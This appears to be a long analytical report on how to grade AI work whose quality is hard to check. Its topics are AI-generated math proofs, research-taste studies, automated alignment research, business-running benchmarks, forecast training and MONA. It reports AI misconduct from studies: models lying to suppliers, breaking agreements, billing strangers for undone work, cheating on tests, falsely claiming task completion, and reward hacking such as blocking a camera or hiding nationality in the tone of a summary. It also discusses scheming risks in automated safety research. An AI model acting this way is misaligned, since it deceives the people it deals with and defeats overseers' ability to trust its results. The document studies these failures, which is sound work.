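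Even specialists did not give an exact score. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best June result at "six or seven" out of ten, because some solutions fell close to the line between minor and major revisions. It also notes that reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, so the two-day meeting was unusually fast. Neither round measured how often the referees missed an error.

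By the October round, producing proofs had become much cheaper than checking them. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and that its ten attempts cost $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic system that uses several models, including Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The system built on an open-weight model, which anybody can download, made major errors in every solution. Wrong answers lost points for the first time, to encourage systems to abstain when they had no sound answer.

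Specialists still spent about as much time as before. Thirty people worked for two days, which is 60 days of specialist time, or roughly a day and a half for each of June's 39 solutions. The verification gap for these problems therefore depends on who finds the proof. A contributor may need weeks to find a proof that another specialist can check in a day or two, but an AI system can now produce one for a few dollars.

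### OpenAI's results of September and October 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the motion can break down in finite time, with a formal version in Lean.

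About 10,000 AI agents produced OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof in 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours formalising it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. When that article appeared, nobody had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) nevertheless treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement.

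Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. This matters for grading because a correct proof can still lack much of what mathematicians want from one, and Lean cannot test for that.

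People also disputed whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. A formal proof can't resolve this dispute, because it is about what the prize problem should require. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, and each published result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. When Leech and colleagues examined the release four days later, OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Those counts are a minimum, since few people could have read much of the material in four days, although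 Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in new mathematics.

Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counted differently. Lean has checked the proofs of those results, but as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The result on the zeta function was among the better supported, because someone outside OpenAI had rerun the formal check.

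Human readers have to check the results that lack a formal proof, and some of these results rely on others. One manuscript contains a claimed proof, 62 pages long, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either one. An error in either would invalidate the proof, even if its own 62 pages contain no mistakes.

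Reading all 722 manuscripts at the pace of First Proof's June meeting would take about 1,100 days of specialist time, and probably much more, since First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages. For results with formal proofs, specialists would only need to check the definitions and statements. Mathematicians will have to decide which of the rest to read first.

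## Research judgement

Choosing which of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to read first takes research judgement. This is the ability to decide which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results, and to decide afterwards whether the evidence is sufficient. Researchers often call the first part "taste". Someone who writes a rubric for research plans needs taste, and someone who writes one for finished papers also needs to know how much evidence a claim requires.

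AI companies seem to have automated research judgement less than related work such as coding. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, notes that agents write much of the code at leading companies, but that a risk assessment of four of these companies found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### How well researchers judge research

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how consistently experts judge papers by having two separate committees review the same ones. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

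These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 25 of every 100 papers and 12 or 13 of those are accepted by both. If the committees chose at random, both would accept only about 6 of the same papers. The reviewers therefore did much better than chance, but their Cohen's kappa would be about 0.33, compared with 0.88 for the two people who graded answers about statutes with the official answer in front of them.

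A single reviewer's rubric would therefore partly reflect personal preference. It could also contain errors that most reviewers share, which the NeurIPS experiments could not detect because they measured only agreement.

Experts' opinions of an idea can also change once someone has tried it. Si and colleagues ran a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. In blind comparisons, experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), researchers carried out ideas from the first. Kanke reports that the model's advantage then disappeared, while Zhong, Xu and colleagues say in *IdeaTaste* (2026) that it narrowed.

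A rubric based on the first set of opinions would have rewarded ideas that looked better on paper than they turned out to be. The experts may have known their field very well, but they hadn't seen the results, and neither has a writer who has to grade a proposal before anyone carries it out.

Researchers also disagree about what a project should do next. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, described recent machine-learning projects and offered two possible next steps for each. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. In a pilot with ten people, 61% of 95 choices matched the project authors' recommendation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The sample is tiny, and Trehan and Chopra deliberately avoid treating the recommended step as correct, so the participants who disagreed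 with it may have had the better idea.

### How well agents choose experiments

Researchers rarely learn how the experiments they decided against would have turned out. Kanke avoided this problem by having every proposed experiment run, including those the proposer ranked last.

Six leading models each received seven NLP papers published in the previous weeks. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five small experiments per paper. It chose a statistic and a threshold for each experiment, gave the probability that the result would pass, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to run. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments and completed 412.

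Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way AI reviewers considered non-obvious. The agents can evidently propose worthwhile experiments, but their rankings were less impressive.

An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent wrote down first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had written them. Their first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

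Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the probability the agent gave to experiment i passing its threshold, and o_i is 1 if it passed and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecast that used only the average pass rate on the other papers scored 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions did about as well as the agents, so the agent's own reading and literature search had not measurably improved its forecasts.

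The thresholds were a poor guide to whether the evidence was sufficient. Four agents or teams tested nearly the same hypothesis, and the AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Across the study, half of the sound experiments that failed still produced informative evidence, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. Rewarding agents for passing their own thresholds would probably teach them to set easy ones.

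All of these labels came from models, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test. The auditors saw the results before judging an experiment's value, which the agents could not do. Both the auditors and the agents tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so some of their agreement may come from this shared habit. Without human judgements, the study cannot show whether the agents or the auditors have good taste. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings had no consequences.

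Kanke, a single researcher, ran five experiments for about $15 in total, including the cost of proposing them. When each experiment costs about $3, a developer can run them all and ignore the ranking. Taste matters much more when a study takes months or needs a large training run, and Kanke's small experiments do not test taste in such studies.

### Matching what a field does next

Zhong and colleagues used human research rather than AI auditors as the standard. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 of the agents' proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026.

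A model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged which of these matched. Rare matches count for more, because each heading has the weight

$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper under heading i. In machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, 28% of papers share a problem with a similar paper, but only 4% share an approach. Matching an approach therefore counts about two and a half times as much.

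On average, the agents matched the human papers 18% as often as those papers matched one another. The agents often worked on the same problems as human researchers but rarely took the same approach. For example, one human paper addressed the time models lose fetching some of their components from slow storage. The researchers retrained the model to reuse the components it had just loaded, while an agent proposed predicting which components the model would need and loading them early. This counts as a mismatch on approach, whether or not the agent's idea would have worked better.

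To find out whether unmatched proposals were bad or just different, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers on a scale of 0 to 100, without knowing which were which.

| | Overall rating: papers | Overall rating: proposals | Expected success: papers | Expected success: proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals and papers that match each other | 50.0 | 39.2 | 69.0 | 54.2 |
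| Proposals and papers with no match | 49.0 | 37.9 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that proposals outside the human record are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The figures for expected success partly support this. But the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by only 1.3 points, and expected success is again an opinion about work nobody had carried out.

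Matching looks even worse as a standard when models are compared. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching and received the highest rating, 46.9. A good measure of judgement should not rank the model with the worst-rated ideas first, although each of these ratings comes from only about 16 proposals.

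A simple rule can also match people's choices without any judgement. In Trehan and Chopra's test, always picking the next step whose wording was closer to the project description would have matched the authors' choices in 80% of pairs, more often than any of the eight models tested.

A field's choices can be wrong. If someone had run this comparison in 1880, proposals to study the luminiferous aether would have scored well. Researchers also follow funding and fashion, and agents that learned to predict those would match the field's choices more often without getting better at judging which research is worth doing.

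In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) rely still more heavily on how a field receives research. They score published papers from six disciplines on seven dimensions and test whether models can reproduce the scores. Citations make up 29.5% of the score and the journal's prestige 15.3%. The weights of the other five dimensions depend on how well each predicted citations and prestige.

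One of the five dimensions, with a weight of 10.1%, is the number of authors and countries on the team. A 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms scores 46.4 overall and 13.8 for its team. If a large international team had published the same paper and scored 100 on this dimension, the overall score would have been 55.1. Such an index may help to predict a paper's reception, but a model trained on it would learn to reward features unrelated to the quality of the research.

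### Rubrics written with hindsight

A researcher who has finished a project knows much more about it than someone who is planning it. The project's paper may describe a control experiment that the authors added only after their first result proved misleading. A rubric writer who has read the paper can require that control, even though they could not have foreseen the need for it.

*PaperBench* (2025) uses this approach to test whether agents can replicate published machine-learning research. The papers' authors helped write its rubrics, which break each replication into many small requirements. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies the approach to planning. A model extracts research goals and rubrics from finished papers, and another model learns to write plans that satisfy the rubrics. The finished papers give the rubric writer expertise to draw on, which the rubric-writing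 model in Ye and Benton's study of research plans did not have.

A paper is a better standard for grading a replication than for grading a plan. A replication is supposed to repeat what the authors did, but a plan need not, and a better plan that takes another approach may lose marks for omitting steps that only the authors' approach required. Papers also include little about approaches that failed, so a rubric based on them may not penalise a plan for repeating one known to fail.

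Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, use benchmark results in place of a writer's opinion. From public leaderboards, they built 11,488 pairs of ideas, each labelled with the idea that scored higher on a given benchmark. A model reads both ideas and predicts which scored higher.

GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time on this task. Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the pairs. It was right 77.1% of the time, or 71.4% when it also had to explain its reasoning. Training on past outcomes therefore seems to improve at least one part of research judgement. The trained models also did well on newer papers from outside NLP.

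But the task is easier than the choices researchers usually face. Mule and colleagues left out pairs with very similar scores, and the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data. More importantly, a leaderboard shows which idea scored higher on a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark was worth working on.

Hindsight is also available only for finished work, so a rubric for a new project cannot draw on that project's results. A model trained on thousands of finished projects may learn lessons that apply to new ones, but when research has moved on to different kinds of questions, nobody can check how well those lessons transfer until the new results arrive.

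### Original authors as graders

Kirgis and colleagues used hindsight to judge agents' research without turning it into a rubric. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

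One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days with $3,000 of credit for model use, plus computing time for experiments.

It did nearly all of the engineering unaided, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. The authors still rejected both papers, which received scores of 2 and 1 respectively on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

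Most of the problems were failures of judgement. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors', then abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried a handful of signals inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their credit unspent.

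The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor concerns, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When a reviewer objected to the basic design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. A rubric with a criterion for each flaw could fail in the same way if its weights don't reflect which flaws matter most.

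It is unclear how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also made the validators for unsolved questions look more accurate than they were.

The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test the newer models used by the agents in Kanke's study. Their method can be repeated with those models if human researchers have first done the work themselves.

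### Errors that nobody detects

Expert reviewers easily saw what was wrong with the agents' two papers. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research whose errors such reviewers would miss. They consider a plan, like ones Carlsmith and others have proposed, in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next generation safe. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, and argue from five premises that the plan could still go badly wrong.

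1. The research must produce an accurate estimate of the probability that the next system is "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Developers will deploy the system if the estimate is low enough.
2. Producing this estimate involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers cannot safely let an advanced system loose to see what it does, so they must rely on proxies such as honesty tests and judge how much these reveal. They must also combine many findings into one estimate and decide which lines of research to pursue.
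3. Because human judgement on these tasks is flawed, agents trained on human feedback will make errors that human reviewers do not notice.
4. Reviewers will find agents' errors harder to spot than those of human researchers.
5. Later experiments expose errors in most fields. Here, developers could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

If all five hold, developers could receive a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even though no agent intended to deceive them.

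The difficulty of combining findings, in the second premise, applies even if every individual paper is sound. Suppose the chance that a system is scheming starts at 50%, and each favourable paper halves the odds. Now suppose that all the papers share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would have come out favourable whether or not the system was scheming. After n papers, the odds of scheming are

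$$\frac{0.9}{2^n} + 0.1$$

to 1. The table compares this with what a reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The true chance never falls below 9.1%, however many papers the agents add. Only work that tests the assumption or doesn't rely on it could lower the chance further.

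Giving each AI-written paper less weight would help, but it would not solve the problem of a shared assumption. One could object that readers who know this research contains errors will trust it less, and so make slow progress rather than become overconfident. But if each paper lowers the odds by a sixth instead of a half, 38 papers have the same effect on a reader who assumes independence as 10 did before, and agents could write the extra 28 quickly.

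Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth premise. Training on human approval favours whatever errors reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the system under test that it is being tested. They can produce more work than people can review, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow. Agents with the same training are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

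Some evidence suggests that agents think alike. In Kanke's study, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first for one of the papers, both when working alone and in teams. However, similar choices are not necessarily wrong.

The evidence for undetected errors is much thinner, as one would expect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents make serious errors under pressure, but the developers caught these errors, just as reviewers caught the errors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The third and fourth premises therefore rest mainly on the history of science and on reasoning about how training works.

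Experiments could test them more directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team then try to find them with the help of AI agents. The first team would know how many errors the second had missed.

### Conclusions that are unsafe to test

The fifth premise depends on the danger of checking. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between the directness and safety of feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but shows less about its effect on people. Danger is therefore another reason a task can be hard to check, besides the six described earlier.

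Griffin argues that this affects alignment research more than research on making AI systems more capable. It is hard to say whether an idea for a more capable system is good, but a good one will eventually make the system do better on benchmarks or earn more money, so developers can observe the result and try again. In alignment research, they cannot deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct their method. They can ask people whether alignment research looks good, but agents trained on their answers may learn only to produce research that looks good.

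Although work on capabilities may produce a dangerous system, Griffin claims that measuring the work's success is usually not dangerous in itself. If that is right, agents could learn to improve capabilities faster than they learn to do alignment research, even if the alignment problem can be solved in principle.

How serious this problem is depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both safe and reasonably direct. Weaker systems provide some such tasks, because their failures do little harm. But methods that work on these systems may not work on systems that could do much more damage.

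### Alignment research with a benchmark

Some alignment research already has such feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on work in an Anthropic programme. Their agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

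For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results for up to 48 hours. Each trial took about half an hour of training on one processor. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

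The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these values, which favours methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models, and mostly to conversations in which another AI system invented new ways to provoke the failure. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

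Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150. In a fairer test of judgement, some agents started from a human idea. They did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

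A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials. Most of the agents that cheated had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods reported as best involved cheating.

The side effects are easier to overlook. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, but their tests could reliably detect only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed because a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as significant.

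These results are good evidence that agents can do useful alignment research when they have something to measure. Chen and colleagues say the work avoids the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe because fixes are tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. That is only partly true, because AI judges score some of the benchmarks and all of the invented conversations.

The tasks were measurable partly because other researchers had already identified the failures and built tests for them. The failures also appeared in small models, where provoking them was safe, and trials were quick enough for the agents to try a method without first judging whether it was worth trying. Claude Opus 4.8 was the same model that had shown poor judgement in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, where it had no score to guide it.

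People still had to decide which failures mattered and whether the benchmarks represented them well. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has been working for days, so each attempt to observe them would require a long and expensive run.

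## Long-horizon strategy

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could test a training method in half an hour, but a government that raises the pension age may wait decades to find out whether it chose well. Although research can also take years, researchers can often repeat an experiment with one thing changed, which strategists can rarely do.

In 2026, the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop sells snacks, candles and books. It may not be clear whether that was a good choice of stock until the lease is nearly over, and by then trade on the street may have risen or fallen for unrelated reasons. Even an experienced shopkeeper who watched all three years would see only one result, partly due to luck, and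 would not see how a grocery would have done there instead. A later shop would not provide an exact comparison, because it would face different conditions.

Someone who writes a rubric for strategy has usually learned from only a few similar cases, which is much less practice and feedback than Kahneman and Klein require for trusting intuition. A developer can instead grade by outcome, either by waiting for the result or by simulating it. The alternative is to grade by foresight, by asking an overseer (a person or model that supervises the agent) whether a step looks wise before anyone knows the result.

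### How many results it takes

Suppose one strategy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. To tell them apart, a developer tries each one n times and compares the success rates. The number of trials needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The first z is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, which means that the test would report a difference between two equally good strategies 5% of the time. The second is 0.84 for a power of 80%, which means that the test would detect the real difference 80% of the time. This gives

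$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.2475 + 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

| Success rate of the better strategy (the other succeeds 50% of the time) | Trials needed of each |
|---|---|
| 51% | 39,200 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 380 |
| 70% | 90 |
| 90% | 17 |

A test of two hospital plans with success rates of 55% and 50% would need 3,120 hospitals, about half of those in the United States. The trials must also be independent. If all the hospitals went through the same recession, their results would provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

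Training doesn't need this much certainty about any one decision. If each strategy is tried once, the better one succeeds while the other fails 27.5% of the time, and the reverse happens 22.5% of the time. The reward favours the better strategy slightly more often, and a model can learn from that over thousands of attempts. The attempts can even concern different decisions, as long as what the model learns from one applies to others. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the measure of success.

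### Simulated and real businesses

Simulations can produce results quickly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered stock by email and set prices. It was scored on its net worth at the end.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended at $476, so a single run would have been a poor measure of how well it managed the machine. In its shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they arrived. It decided to close the business, then tried to contact the FBI because its account was still being charged the daily fee.

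Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and scores the final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 (± $1,181). If the ± figures are standard deviations, five runs are enough to tell Astra from Opus 5, but telling the two Claude models apart would take about 750 runs of each.

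These scores compare models as a whole, including their skill at bargaining and keeping records. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent business simulation, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded. A developer could investigate why by rerunning a simulation with one decision changed, which is impossible in a real business. This works best when nothing else varies between runs. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that the suppliers in both versions of Vending-Bench are language models, whose replies differ from run to run. It uses reproducible supplier behaviour instead.

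A simulation's usefulness also depends on how accurately it models the world. In the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o set each product's usual price, its baseline sales and how strongly customers respond to price changes. If these values were wrong, an AI trained in the simulation would learn a pricing strategy that fails with real customers.

An agent can also earn a high balance in ways its developer would not want. The Vending-Bench 2 instructions say the agent will be judged "solely" on its final balance. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, when three models competed on the same simulated street, Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements, ignored valid refund requests and lied to suppliers about rival quotes. None of this directly lowered its score.

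Testing AI on real businesses avoids the errors of a simulated world, but the results take longer. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money.

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
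| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The model that sold nothing came first because it spent the least, and a model that did nothing would have beaten all three. Training on this score would discourage spending on advertising, although a new business may need to advertise for weeks before it makes a profit. A longer test would be fairer but would produce fewer results.

A similar test in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, while most of the other models spent much of the time idle. A reward based on revenue would have given all seven the same score. If one stranger had paid before Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, Qwen 3.8 would have received the highest reward because of its fraud.

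### Training on resolved forecasts

Every strategy relies on predictions, such as how many customers will accept a higher price. Developers can grade thousands of predictions by asking the AI about past events and hiding everything published after each question's date.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains Qwen3-32B this way. The model makes four separate forecasts for each event. Once the outcome is known, each forecast's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, and GRPO compares the four rewards.

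Suppose the forecasts for an event are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Under the log score, the rewards are −1.20, −0.69, −0.51 and −0.22, so training makes the model more likely to answer 80%, even if the evidence at the time supported 50%. On other questions, the event won't happen and the low forecasts will earn more. Over many questions, these chance effects average out, and the model earns the most by giving the probability that the evidence supports. The Brier score has the same property.

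The results so far are encouraging. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones for training. The average forecast of seven trained models had a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than much larger models of the time. Simulated bets using this forecast on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, returned 10%, although the profit was only $52.

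The model in *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also learned to search for its own evidence. After it was trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, its calibration (how well its stated probabilities match how often events happen) improved by 30% to 40%. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The difference in scores could easily be chance, and Anthropic had released several stronger models by then. But a small model roughly matching a much more expensive one is a good sign for this type of training.

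Training a model on long-range forecasts is harder because a five-year forecast made today will not resolve until 2031. A developer could instead use questions from 2015 that resolved in 2020, but the answers are probably in a current model's training data, and filtering the model's web searches will not remove what it has already learned.

A strategist also has to predict what would happen under each option, but only the chosen option produces a result. A model trained on resolved forecasts may learn to predict whether a hospital will open a clinic, but get little practice at predicting what would have happened if the hospital had not opened one.

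### Grading each step by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a way to train agents on an overseer's foresight. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its developer would not want. It mainly targets hacks that take several steps, because an overseer may not understand what the steps are leading to.

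In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to a high total reward, including rewards that arrive much later. With r_j as the reward at step j and T as the last step, the agent at step i learns to maximise

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} r_j\right]$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's opinion:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here r_i^I is the immediate reward, and r_i^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the step's consequences, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later success that the overseer did not foresee.

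Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

- Programming: a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that poor programs passed. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
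- Loans: a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did not.
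- A grid game: an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the published data to confirm the contrast in the grid game. A neural network cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA.

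The protection depends on not basing approval on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a frozen model would finish the loan task, the agent again learned to signal nationality. A developer who uses the agent's actual results to correct the overseer's opinion therefore risks losing this protection.

MONA also gives up some performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because its value would surprise the overseer. They intend MONA for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for current ones, whose mistakes do limited harm.

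Heath also replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath trained these agents very briefly and attributes the failure to that, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a learned overseer could work.

MONA does not prevent an agent from misleading the overseer within a single step, for example with a persuasive but wrong memo. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *MONA* replies that a person is easier to fool about the result of a weeks-long task than about one step of it. That seems right for steps that someone can assess separately, but the value of a strategic step, such as buying land, often depends on what comes after it.

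### How well experts foresee results

The best-known study of expert forecasting is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. It found that experts struggled to beat forecasters from other fields and, on matters such as changes of leader, simple extrapolation from past rates. Most of its forecasts covered five years or less. People often summarise the study as showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects that summary.

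A small part of the project asked forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues could finally score these forecasts in 2022. The table shows average Brier scores over the three periods, where lower is better.

| Topic | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

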